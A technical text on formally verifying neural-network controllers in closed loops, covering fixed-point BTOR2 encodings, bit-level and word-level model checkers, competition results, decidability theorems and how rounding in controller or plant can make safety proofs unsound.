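BTOR2, the standard input language for word-level hardware model checkers, has bit-vectors and arrays but no real numbers. The plant's equations therefore have to fit into fixed-point arithmetic as well. With 11 fractional bits, the lag in the cruise control benchmark becomes

a' = (1677·a + 371·u) / 2048.

Each coefficient is off by about 0.00012. If a and u stay between −10 and 10 m/s², this changes the next acceleration by up to 0.0023 m/s², and the division adds a rounding error. BTOR2 allows free inputs, so the model can cover both errors with a term w, as in the real-arithmetic encoding.

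Rounding can also stop slow movement in the model. Suppose a car closes in on the one ahead at 3 centimetres per second, so the gap shrinks by 3 millimetres per control period. A model that rounds this change down to a multiple of 1/256 metre leaves the gap the same in every period, while the real gap shrinks by 1.8 metres in a minute. The plant can have a different word length from the network, and more fractional bits for the position would fix this with little extra computation, since a plant has few variables and its equations need little arithmetic.

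### The braking example in BTOR2

A BTOR2 file is a numbered list of lines. A "sort" line declares a width and a "state" line declares a register. "Init" and "next" lines give a register its first value and its next-state function, and a "bad" line marks the unsafe states. The other lines define constants or compute one value from earlier lines. Here is the braking example with eight-bit words and four fractional bits, so that 16 stands for 1 and 8 for 0.5:

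```
1 sort bitvec 1
2 sort bitvec 8
3 zero 2
4 one 2
5 constd 2 8
6 constd 2 16
7 state 2 x
8 state 2 y
9 init 2 7 3      ; x = 0
10 init 2 8 5     ; y = 0.5
11 slt 1 8 3      ; is y negative?
12 ite 2 11 3 8   ; r = ReLU(y)
13 sra 2 12 4     ; 0.5*r, rounded down
14 sub 2 8 13     ; y - 0.5*r
15 add 2 7 8      ; x + y
16 next 2 7 15
17 next 2 8 14
18 sgte 1 7 6     ; is x at least 1?
19 bad 18
```

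This circuit is unsafe, although the original loop is safe. In sixteenths, the speed goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. Half of 1 then rounds down to 0, so the network stops braking and the cart rolls on at a speed of 1. Its positions are 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 and 16, and it touches the wall at step 5. If line 13 rounded up instead, the speed would drop to 0 and the cart would stop at 15.

The next step is bit-blasting to AIGER, a format with only one-bit registers, inputs, two-input AND gates, and inverters. An adder needs about seven AND gates per bit, three for each of two exclusive-ors and one for the carry. A shift by a fixed distance needs none, because it only reconnects wires. The braking example becomes a circuit with 16 registers and about a hundred AND gates.

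### The size of a realistic controller

The earlier network with 4 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 1 output can be encoded with 16 bits for every weight and value. Each evaluation performs one multiplication for each of its 4,416 weights and about as many additions. The BTOR2 file needs more than 9,000 lines.

Because the weights are constants, the circuit can add shifted copies of the input instead of using full multipliers. For example, it can compute 15x as 16x − x, which takes one subtraction, instead of 8x + 4x + 2x + x, which takes three additions. If the circuit can subtract as well as add, about a third of a constant's digits are nonzero on average. A 16-bit weight then takes between four and five additions or subtractions, each about 17 bits wide, plus one wider addition to add the product to the running sum. The total is roughly 110 one-bit adders, or 770 AND gates, per weight.

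| Part of the circuit | Multiplications by constants | AND gates (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the network | 4,416 | 3,400,000 |
| 128 ReLUs with a cap | 0 | 6,000 |
| Linear plant with four variables and one command | 20 | 15,000 |

The estimate assumes weights that use all 16 bits. Trained weights are often small and have fewer digits, which might reduce the gate count by a third. At 8 bits, the same calculation gives about 1.1 million gates.

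A circuit can also share work between weights. The output x of each unit in the first hidden layer is multiplied by 64 weights in the second. If one weight is 3 and another is 6, the circuit can compute 3x and shift it left by one bit to get 6x. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, use a list of rules to look for such overlaps. Exact repeats are common only at low precision. If the weights are evenly distributed, about eight pairs among the 64 coincide at 8 bits, and usually none at 16. In *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (edited by Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026), Fiege and Lange prove that finding the smallest circuit for a whole weight matrix is NP-complete.

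The state of the loop fits in 64 registers, 16 for each of the plant's four variables, and the feed-forward network adds none. The difficulty is therefore in the arithmetic that computes the next state. To determine how one bit of the next speed depends on the current state, a SAT solver has to work through almost all of the 3.4 million gates. Carries make this harder, because changing the lowest bit of one product can flip the highest bit of the sum.

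Bounded model checking over fifty control periods would need about 170 million gates, because it copies the loop's circuit for each period. IC3/PDR avoids the copies but has to include the network in a very large number of queries.

Reusing a single multiplier would save gates but require more registers. Each control period would then take 4,416 steps of the circuit, and the intermediate values of the 128 units would add 2,048 register bits. An automatic translator does something similar with a program that loops over its weights. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CPV, a tool that translates C programs into BTOR2 and stores the current program location and each variable in separate registers. CPV could translate more than 70% of over 16,000 benchmark programs, and it solved the second-largest number in a comparison with five software verifiers.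 Controllers often exist as C code already, so this would be a convenient way to obtain the circuit. To get a circuit of the size estimated here, however, the programmer would have to unroll the loops over the weights.

### What the engines do with such a circuit

ABC and rIC3 are bit-level tools. According to *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, rIC3 translates a BTOR2 file to AIGER and uses ABC to simplify the result, for example by merging gates that always carry the same value. The competition version then runs 16 searches in parallel: 11 variants of IC3, four of bounded model checking and one of k-induction.

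rIC3 has its own SAT solver for IC3, designed for queries that take milliseconds. The solver saves time by ignoring every part of the circuit that can't influence the bits in question. This works well for a processor, where most registers depend on a small part of the logic. In a neural control loop it helps only with quantities such as the position, whose next value depends on the current speed and not on the command. Every query about the speed involves the network. The tool's developers themselves describe it as relatively inefficient on arithmetic logic, because it no longer knows which bits belong to the same number.

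The loss of word structure also affects the invariant. A bit-level clause excludes the states in which certain bits have certain values. Suppose a proof needs the inequality x + y < 1, where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and have 16 fractional bits each. One clause can exclude all states in which both numbers are at least 0.5, because their highest bits are then both 1. Excluding x = 0.75 and y = 0.25 takes another clause, and excluding x = 0.25 and y = 0.75 takes a third. With n bits per number, excluding every violating pair takes 2ⁿ − 1 clauses, or 65,535 for 16 bits.

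rIC3 has an option that can help here. It allows clauses to mention internal signals of the circuit as well as registers. If the circuit already computes x + y, the carry out of that sum is such a signal, and one clause is enough. The braking example computes x + y but needs an inequality about x + 2y, which does not occur in the circuit. In tests on 840 hardware problems, turning this option on reduced the number solved from 606 to 564, although it solved 12 that no other tested configuration could.

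AVR and Pono are word-level tools, which keep each number as a unit and pass their queries to a bit-vector SMT solver. AVR restricts IC3's clauses to terms that already appear in the circuit description. Pono offers this method and also IC3ia, which adds predicate abstraction to IC3. IC3ia treats x + y < 1 as a single predicate, and does the same for x + 2y ≤ 1 once an interpolant supplies it. The SMT solver still has to evaluate the network in each query, usually by bit-blasting. Working on words can therefore shorten the invariant, but it does not make the arithmetic much faster.

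### Competition results

Hardware model checkers compete regularly, most recently in October 2025, judging by the proceedings of the 2026 conference. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the results on 330 bit-vector problems, which one track posed in BTOR2 and another in AIGER. Each tool had one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem.

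| Tool | Works on | Solved in AIGER | Solved in BTOR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rIC3 | bits | 274 | 267 |
| SuperCAR | bits | 255 | 248 |
| ABC (Superprove) | bits | 255 | did not take part |
| AVR | words | did not take part | 233 |
| Pono | words | did not take part | 212 |

rIC3 won both tracks, as it had in 2024. Of the 274 problems it solved in AIGER, 175 were proofs of safety and 99 were violations. ABC ran outside the ranking, in a version from 2020, and still tied for third on the number of problems solved. Pono won a separate track with arrays, which rIC3 can't handle, by solving 165 of 310 problems.

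In the AIGER track, tools had to supply a certificate for every proof, and a separate program checked each certificate. It rejected nine of the 992 certificates for safe systems. The word-level tracks required checkable counterexamples but no certificates of safety. Certificates are an advantage of the gate-level route for a safety-critical controller, since nobody has to trust the model checker itself.

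IC3ia did best in an older comparison by Cimatti and colleagues, who ran it against bit-level IC3 on 205 bit-vector problems with limits of 20 minutes and 3 gigabytes for each. IC3ia solved 153, ABC's combination of several methods solved 146, nuXmv's bit-level IC3 solved 124 and ABC's PDR engine solved 107. But on the 840 hardware problems mentioned above, Pono's IC3ia solved only 311, while ABC's PDR engine solved 516 and rIC3 solved 606.

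The benchmarks probably account for much of the difference. The 205 problems came from software verification: programs from the software verification competition, test cases for a tool that generates loop invariants, and models that originally used real numbers. Proofs about such programs often depend on comparisons between variables, which IC3ia can express as single predicates. The 840 problems came from hardware competitions. A neural control loop resembles the programs in having few variables and perhaps an invariant made of a few inequalities. But its transition logic is almost entirely multiplications and additions, unlike that of either group. These rankings are therefore weak evidence about which engine would better suit a neural control loop.

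### Quantised networks without a plant

Much more is known about quantised networks on their own. Giacobbe and colleagues encoded an entire network as a bit-vector formula and gave it to the SMT solver Boolector. Their main example is a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They checked whether the network is robust on a given image, meaning that changing each pixel by at most one or two grey levels cannot change its answer.

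They found that robustness is not monotonic in the number of bits, and rounding a single number shows why. With one, two and three fractional bits, 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. A requirement that the value be at least 0.3 holds with one bit, fails with two and holds with three. In the digit classifier, some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. A proof for one word length therefore does not establish robustness for another, even a longer one.

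The table compares the quantised versions with the same network over the real numbers, which Reluplex had checked, on 244 images.

| Bits | Median time | Robust images | Robust only over the reals | Robust only when quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
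| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The overall share of robust images rises with precision, and at 9 or 10 bits the real-valued analysis is rarely wrong. Even rare errors are unacceptable in a safety proof, but the figures suggest that a 16-bit controller would behave much like its real-valued original in a single evaluation. Small differences can still accumulate over many steps of a closed loop, as they do in the braking example.

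The order of the additions also affects the running time, even though it doesn't change the function that the formula describes. The times above are for an encoding that splits each sum into halves, then quarters and so on. When Giacobbe and colleagues instead added the products one after another, the median time at 6 bits rose to 3 hours 25 minutes, and every instance at 7 bits or more timed out after 16 hours. A larger convolutional network with 2,238 neurons was feasible at 6 bits but not at 7.

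Henzinger and colleagues made this encoding much faster, although they proved that the problem is harder in the worst case than for real-valued networks. Their method first computes an interval for every intermediate value. As in Reluplex, these bounds remove the case distinction for many units. The method also uses the intervals to work out how many bits each sum needs. In the 16-bit controller, the simple rule reserves 39 bits for a sum of 64 products, but 28 bits are enough if each value has 12 fractional bits and the sum stays between −8 and 8. Finally, the method shares multiplications.

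On a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5 with the same SAT solver. Almost all of the gain came from the intervals and from removing case distinctions in the ReLUs. The full method solved 318 instances, compared with 88 without the simplified ReLUs, 315 without the narrower words, and 316 without shared multiplications. These results give little reason to expect that a more compact multiplier circuit alone would make a model checker fast enough.

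The intervals work best when the input region is small. The method solved every instance with changes of one grey level, but only 56% with changes of four. On a harder set of clothing images, the share dropped from 87% to 41%. An inductive proof about a control loop must cover the whole operating region, where positions and speeds vary far more than four levels out of 255, so the intervals would leave many more units undecided. But a control network has only a few inputs, so splitting its region into smaller boxes is more practical than for an image.

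Sena and colleagues treat the network as a C program and check it with software model checkers such as ESBMC, which translate the code into formulas for an SMT solver. They write the input assumptions and the required output as statements in the program. Their method computes intervals for the variables, removes code that can't affect the result and replaces sigmoid and tanh with lookup tables. In 52 test cases from image classification and general machine learning, they either verified the network or found adversarial inputs. Networks with hundreds of neurons took less than an hour. Because the tool analyzes the implementation, it uses the same rounding as the code, in both fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic.

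### CERN's cooling-tower controller

The controller for the cooling towers at CERN is closer to practice, though the network was a preliminary version not yet in operation. The network has four hidden layers of eight units each. It takes three temperatures as input and selects one of three operating modes and a fan speed. It imitates an optimising controller that would need too much memory and computing power for the industrial computer on site. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* gives the time each tool took to check six kinds of property. The times for the first two kinds, which consist of several queries, are averages.

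| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some input leads to a given mode | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s |
| Some input leads to a given range of fan speeds | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60% to 100% | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | not possible |
| Higher temperatures do not end ventilation mode | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s |
| The output layer does not overflow | 11 s | not possible | not possible |
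| A small change in temperature does not change the mode | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | not possible |

PLCverif passes the code to CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. It is the only one of the three tools that uses the same number types as the running controller, and the only one that could express every property. nnenum was by far the fastest, but it accepts only networks with a single output, so the team had to split the network in two and leave out the final softmax layer.

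The checks found that, for some temperatures, the network selects ventilation mode with a fan speed outside the permitted range, and the team reproduced such a case in a simulator of the industrial computer. Only the overflow property held without exceptions.

Testing all inputs was faster than PLCverif for most of these properties. With temperatures in steps of a tenth of a degree, there are only 273,921 combinations, and the team tested them for all properties together in 288 seconds. At the same speed, testing the 2⁶⁴ combinations for a controller with four 16-bit inputs would take about 600 million years.

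The check for small temperature changes covers two consecutive controller cycles but does not model the tower between them, so the temperatures in the second cycle do not depend on the fan speed in the first. Like the results on digit classifiers and on Sena and colleagues' test cases, these results show only which commands the network can give. The team lists closed-loop properties as future work.

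### Controllers built as Boolean circuits

If multiplication is the main obstacle, one can train a controller without it. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) build controllers from small lookup tables instead of weighted sums, train them by gradient descent, as with ordinary networks, and then compile them into circuits for a programmable chip. The circuit computes a command in one or a few clock cycles. On five simulated robot tasks, including one with a many-jointed humanoid, these controllers performed about as well as conventional networks.

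Each table can represent any Boolean function of its few one-bit inputs. With six inputs, it stores 64 bits, one for each combination of input values. The controller quantises each measurement into a few bits, and the last tables select a command from a finite list. Quantisation thus divides the state space into boxes, and the controller gives the same command everywhere within a box.

For a bit-level model checker, this controller needs no number format, rounding rule or weight scaling, because once trained it is already a circuit. A six-input table takes at most 93 AND gates, so eight tables use about as many gates as one 16-bit weight in the earlier estimate. A controller with 1,000 tables would have fewer than 100,000 gates, compared with 3.4 million. The plant would still need its 20 multiplications, and the engineer would still have to round the plant's motion, but the circuit would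 be much more like the chip designs that tools such as rIC3 handle well.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do verify such controllers in closed loop, in three tasks: cruise control, docking and steering a car. Their method, ReachECO, encloses the plant's continuous motion in boxes instead of turning the plant into a circuit. The controller gives a single command in each of its own boxes, so the analysis never has to bound a network's output. When a proof fails, ReachECO patches the controller's circuit to change the command in selected boxes, leaving its behaviour in all other boxes unchanged.

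## What each route can decide in principle

When a model checker runs out of time, a faster computer may be enough, or no proof may exist in the checker's language. Decidability theorems help distinguish these cases. Over exact real numbers, an algorithm can answer every linear question about one pass through a ReLU network, but no algorithm can answer every safety question about a closed loop. With fixed-width numbers, an algorithm can answer both kinds of question, although it may take impractically long.

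### One pass and a fixed number of passes

The basic question about a single pass through the network is whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. This problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired some gaps in it.

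*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) outlines how to check a solution in polynomial time given only its activation pattern. Fixing that pattern makes the network linear, so linear programming can settle the rest.

Verifying a ReLU network is at least as hard as any problem in NP, because a network can imitate a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. If s is the sum of the three values in a clause, then ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. For n clauses, a last unit adds these results and subtracts n − 1, so it outputs 1 only if every clause is true. One way to exclude fractional inputs is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each input x, which for x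 between 0 and 1 holds only at the two ends. A verifier that always ran in polynomial time could therefore decide in polynomial time whether each such formula can be satisfied, and no known algorithm does that.

Checking safety over a fixed number of control periods is much like checking a single network, because k copies of a ReLU network and a piecewise-linear plant form one larger network. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proves that safety over k steps is coNP-complete, even when the plant has several possible next states. A computer can therefore quickly check a proposed violation. Properties that mix "in every future" with "in some future" are harder to check. That problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long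 it takes.

Branching also makes verification slow in practice. Akintunde and colleagues tested the pilot-advice benchmark with three possible accelerations per step, which gives 3ᵏ separate optimisation problems for k steps, or 729 for six. In the encounter that stayed safe throughout, checking six steps took 13 minutes with eight parallel processes. When they combined all branches into a single problem, checking four steps exceeded the two-hour limit.

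### A closed loop can run any program

Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability is undecidable by turning a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, into a closed loop. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (0 stays 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

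The state of the loop consists of the current line p and the counters c and d. The network computes the next values of all three, and the plant simply adopts them. For every line ℓ, the network first needs a signal that is 1 if ℓ is the current line and 0 otherwise:

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p)).

The zero test combines this signal with the counter as z = ReLU(a − c), which is 1 if the line is current and c is 0, and 0 otherwise. The formulas below implement the instructions on c and serve the same function as the units in the published construction.

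| Instruction on line ℓ | Next line | Next value of c |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c | p + a | c + a |
| Subtract 1 from c | p + a | ReLU(c − a) |
| Jump to line m if c = 0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·z | c |

In the last row, a successful test gives ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m, and a failed one gives ℓ + 1. The network evaluates the formulas for all lines in parallel. Every formula except the current line's returns the old state, so with n lines before "stop", the output layer adds the n results and subtracts n − 1 copies of the old state.

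If we declare the program's stop line unsafe, the loop is unsafe exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided safety for every loop would therefore decide which programs stop, which no algorithm can do. The network has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and the loop starts in a single state.

A single hidden layer is also enough. Schilling and Zimmermann place the six layers side by side in one wide layer and pass the intermediate results through the plant, so what took one control period takes seven. A signal cycling through seven extra variables marks when the result counts. The number of inputs and outputs now grows with the program.

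Reachability remains undecidable even if either the plant or the controller is linear. Akintunde and colleagues show this with a similar proof, which stores the contents of a Turing machine's tape in the digits of two real numbers and can carry out the calculation in either the controller or the plant. Limiting every variable to a bounded range doesn't make the problem decidable either. In an older construction by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, which Schilling and Zimmermann cite, the units' values stay between 0 and 1, but unlimited precision still allows them to store an unlimited amount of memory.

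### Which answer a search can guarantee

Schilling and Zimmermann also give a procedure that finds every violation. They write real numbers as infinite sequences of binary digits and represent the network as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads such sequences and accepts one if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. These automata can add numbers, multiply them by rational constants and compare them. The method works only if such an automaton can also describe the plant, a property they call ω-regular. Plants that switch between finitely many linear update rules with rational coefficients qualify. This includes the braking example, since halving a speed moves its binary digits one place to the right.

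For k = 0, 1, 2, ..., the procedure joins k copies of the loop into one automaton and checks whether it accepts any run from an initial state to an unsafe one. The problem is semi-decidable, because the procedure finds a violation at some k if the loop is unsafe but runs forever if it is safe. This guarantee is less useful to someone who wants a proof of safety. Bounded model checking in linear real arithmetic (LRA) gives the same guarantee when all the sets and rules are linear. The automata also handle sets that no finite list of linear inequalities can describe, such as the whole numbers.

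No procedure can prove every safe loop of this kind safe, because the problem is undecidable. If such a procedure existed, we could decide the problem by running it alongside the search for violations, since one of the two would always finish.

This limits inductive invariants too. Because LRA is decidable, a program could list all LRA formulas and check the three conditions for each. If every safe loop had an invariant in LRA, this search would eventually confirm every safe loop, which we have just ruled out. Some safe ReLU loops therefore have no invariant that LRA can express. Nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) is also decidable, so the same argument shows that some safe loops have no invariant in NRA either. k-induction and IC3/PDR can't prove such loops safe, whatever interpolants the solver returns. The braking example does have an invariant, but a search that follows predecessor regions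 runs forever without finding it.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's question

For smooth networks, even verifying a single forward pass raises Tarski's question of whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Isac and colleagues show that if it is, then verification for sigmoid and tanh networks is decidable too.

Their proof of the converse needs a third, less common unit, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the three functions combine to give a logarithm:

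σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so a verifier for networks with NLReLU, a logarithmic activation, could also answer questions about multiplication, and from there about exponentials. No such reduction has been proved for networks without NLReLU. Verification of networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh might therefore be decidable even if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation, whose decidability Tarski asked about, is not.

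In the 1990s, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. The conjecture states that if none of n complex numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links them. It would imply, for example, that no such equation links e and π. A decision procedure has to recognise when an expression with exponentials is exactly zero, which calculating more digits can never establish, although it can show that a value isn't zero. The conjecture helps because it implies that such an expression can equal zero only for algebraic reasons.

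Whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with exponentiation appears to have remained an open question through 2026. In March, *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gave explicit axioms that settle every such statement. An algorithm could then search for a proof of a statement and of its negation at the same time, and one search would succeed. But this result also assumes Schanuel's conjecture, which *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) still treated as unproved in November.

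Weaker results hold without it. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a verification method for loops with sigmoid controllers, proves that one pass is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. Isac and colleagues cite a result that, if the user accepts a small error in the output, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks, as it is for ReLU networks. In a loop, sigmoid units can also simulate any computer program, so a positive answer to Tarski's question wouldn't make closed loops decidable.

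Sine is a greater obstacle to decidability than the exponential. Real arithmetic with both functions and the constants π and ln 2 is undecidable. An unrestricted sine can define the integers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. This argument doesn't apply to a vehicle whose heading stays within one full turn.

### Why fixed-width searches end

A loop with 64 state bits has 2⁶⁴ states, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Because this number is finite, k-induction is guaranteed to finish if it requires all states in a sequence to differ. IC3/PDR also finishes. Each clause it adds to a frame removes at least one state, so it can add only finitely many clauses to each frame. Each frame also contains the one before it. With N states, a chain of strictly growing sets has at most N + 1 members, so two neighbouring frames must eventually be equal unless the search finds a violation first.

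In the eight-bit braking circuit that rounds the braking command up, the cart stops at 15 sixteenths. K-induction succeeds on this version at k = 145, although over the reals it fails for every k. The longest misleading sequence starts with the cart at 15, moving away from the wall at speed −1. The cart passes through 144 safe positions down to −128, and then its position wraps round to 127, which is beyond the wall. With 16-bit words and eight fractional bits, the same sequence has 33,024 safe positions. If the loop contained the 16-bit controller, which has 3.4 million gates, the step case at k = 33,025 would have more than 100 billion gates.

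Treating overflow as a violation would remove this sequence, but the general bound still grows exponentially with the number of bits. Memory is less of an obstacle in theory. A 1983 result, which Alsmann and colleagues use in their proofs, implies that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether a circuit can reach a bad state, though the algorithm can still take exponential time.

### Quantised networks in a single pass

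Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues show that this result depends on the language for properties and on how the problem states the word length, whereas many readers had attributed the hardness to quantisation itself. Properties can be written as linear inequalities or as bit-vector formulas that refer to single bits. If the word length is given in unary, the description grows in proportion to it, as it does when the problem lists all weights in their stored form. If it is given in binary, 20 digits can specify a length of one million bits.

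| Numbers in the network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Weights already stored at the given width | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width stated in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width stated in binary, fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, all widths stated in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

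NEXPTIME, in the last row, contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It is unknown whether general floating-point numbers are that much harder. They are difficult because adding two of them requires shifting one by the difference of their exponents, which can be huge.

The PSPACE-hardness proof depends on numbers with very many bits. Consider the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y are true or false. The construction stores the two values of x as the constant 01, and the network's input supplies two bits for y. The network then compares them bit by bit, and the result must be 11, which y = 10 achieves. With 30 "for every" variables, each number needs 2³⁰ bits, or about a billion. A controller with 16-bit weights belongs in the second row of the table, so verifying a single pass is in theory no harder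 than it is with exact fractions. Something else, such as the size of the multiplier circuits, must explain why the bit-vector solvers in the previous section are slow.

### Short proofs for particular loops

Although the general problem is undecidable, a particular loop can still be easy to verify, even one built from a counter program. Take this program:

0. Add 1 to c.
1. If c = 0, jump to line 3.
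2. If d = 0, jump to line 0.
3. Stop.

The program runs forever and c grows without limit, so the ReLU loop that encodes it, with line 3 as the unsafe state, has infinitely many reachable states. But the loop has a short inductive invariant: d is 0, and either the line is 0 and c is at least 0, or the line is 1 or 2 and c is at least 1. Line 0 raises c to at least 1, so the test on line 1 fails, and line 2 leads back to line 0. An SMT solver can check this very quickly.

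Training is unlikely to produce a controller that runs counter programs, and the encoding relies on exact values that sensor noise would corrupt. Even so, the theorems do not guarantee that a trained loop has an invariant of manageable size, so on the exact route, a week of model checking without an answer shows very little. It makes sense to run bounded model checking alongside the search for an invariant, because for a ReLU network with a linear plant, bounded model checking will find any violation if it runs long enough.

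## Rounding in the controller, exact motion in the plant

In a deployed control loop, the controller's processor rounds every value it computes, while the car or cart it steers moves continuously. Infinite-state model checking with real arithmetic treats the controller's computations as exact, while bit-blasting with bit-vectors rounds the plant's motion as well. Either method can therefore prove the model safe when the real system is unsafe.

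The best argument for bit-vectors is that they match the deployed controller. A fixed-point controller is a sequence of integer operations, so a bit-vector formula can reproduce every command exactly, including the effects of rounding and overflow. If the model checker finds a bad command, an engineer can feed the same input to the chip and get the same bits. A check that uses exact arithmetic can miss such a command, because rounding alone can push a network's output past a limit.

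Real arithmetic matches the physics of the plant, which has no smallest distance or speed and in which small effects add up for as long as it runs. A finite-precision model restricts the plant to a grid of values set by the engineer's choice of number format, but the real plant is nearly always between grid points.

### A proof over the reals and a collision

Suppose the controller in the braking example stores numbers with three fractional bits, so it can only command multiples of 0.125. The plant's motion stays exact. At speed 0.125 the network should brake by 0.0625, which is halfway between two commands.

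| Step | Speed, command truncated | Position | Speed, halves rounded up | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 |

As in the eight-bit circuit, truncation makes the speed stick, here at 0.125, and the cart hits the wall at step 4. The invariant x + 2y ≤ 1 still proves the exact loop safe, but the proof does not carry over to the truncating controller. If the controller rounds halves up instead, the cart again stops short of the wall, at 0.875.

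More bits delay the collision but don't prevent it. With F fractional bits and truncation, the cart hits the wall at step F + 1, so 16 bits delay it to step 17. Single-precision floating point has the same flaw, because half of its smallest positive number, 2⁻¹⁴⁹, rounds to zero. The cart would touch the wall at step 150 if a sensor could report such a speed. The model that the proof covers omits friction, which would have stopped any physical cart long before then.

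### A bit-level proof and a plant that moves

Rounding the plant causes the opposite error, as with the slowly closing gap between two cars that never shrank in the fixed-point model. Similarly, an object that drifts towards a wall by 0.001 per step stays still if the circuit stores its position with eight fractional bits. A hardware model checker will immediately prove that the object never reaches the wall, because "the position is 0" is an inductive invariant, even though the real object moves 1 unit in 1,000 steps.

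Rounding in the sensor can combine the two errors. The version of the braking controller that rounds halves up looked safe, but only because the cart started at exactly 0.5 and its speed stayed on the grid. Suppose it starts slightly slower, at 0.49, and the sensor rounds the speed down to a multiple of 0.125:

| Step | Position | True speed | Measured speed | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
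| 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.075 | 0.115 | 0 | 0 |

The cart has hit the wall by step 5, although it started more slowly than before. A circuit with three fractional bits for every quantity can't represent a speed of 0.49 or 0.115, so it can't produce a run like this one. The exact loop is also safe from this start, so only a model with a rounding controller and a continuous plant shows the collision.

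### Rounding as a bounded disturbance

One remedy is to stay with real arithmetic and add an error term to the command, as in the earlier treatment of discretisation error. For the braking example this gives

y' = y − 0.5·ReLU(y) + w, with −δ ≤ w ≤ δ.

A proof for this model covers every controller whose command is within δ of the exact one, whatever its number format. The formula also stays in linear real arithmetic, so the real-arithmetic tools still apply.

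In the braking example the proof now fails, and it should. While the cart rolls forward, one step changes the quantity in the invariant to

x' + 2y' = x + 2y + 2w.

The cart starts with x + 2y = 1, the largest value the invariant allows, so any positive error violates the invariant. No other invariant can prove safety, because the disturbed model is unsafe. A constant error of w = δ keeps the speed from falling below 2δ, so the cart keeps rolling until it hits the wall. With three fractional bits, truncating half of the speed loses at most 1/16, and an error of 1/16 in every step holds the speed at 0.125. The truncating controller gets stuck at this same speed, so the solver's counterexamples include the actual collision.

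A symmetric bound can also be too conservative. If the speed is on the grid, rounding halves up can only make the cart brake harder, so w lies between −1/16 and 0. Then x + 2y never increases, and the old invariant proves this version safe. With the truncating sensor, w can be positive again and the proof fails, as the run from 0.49 shows it should.

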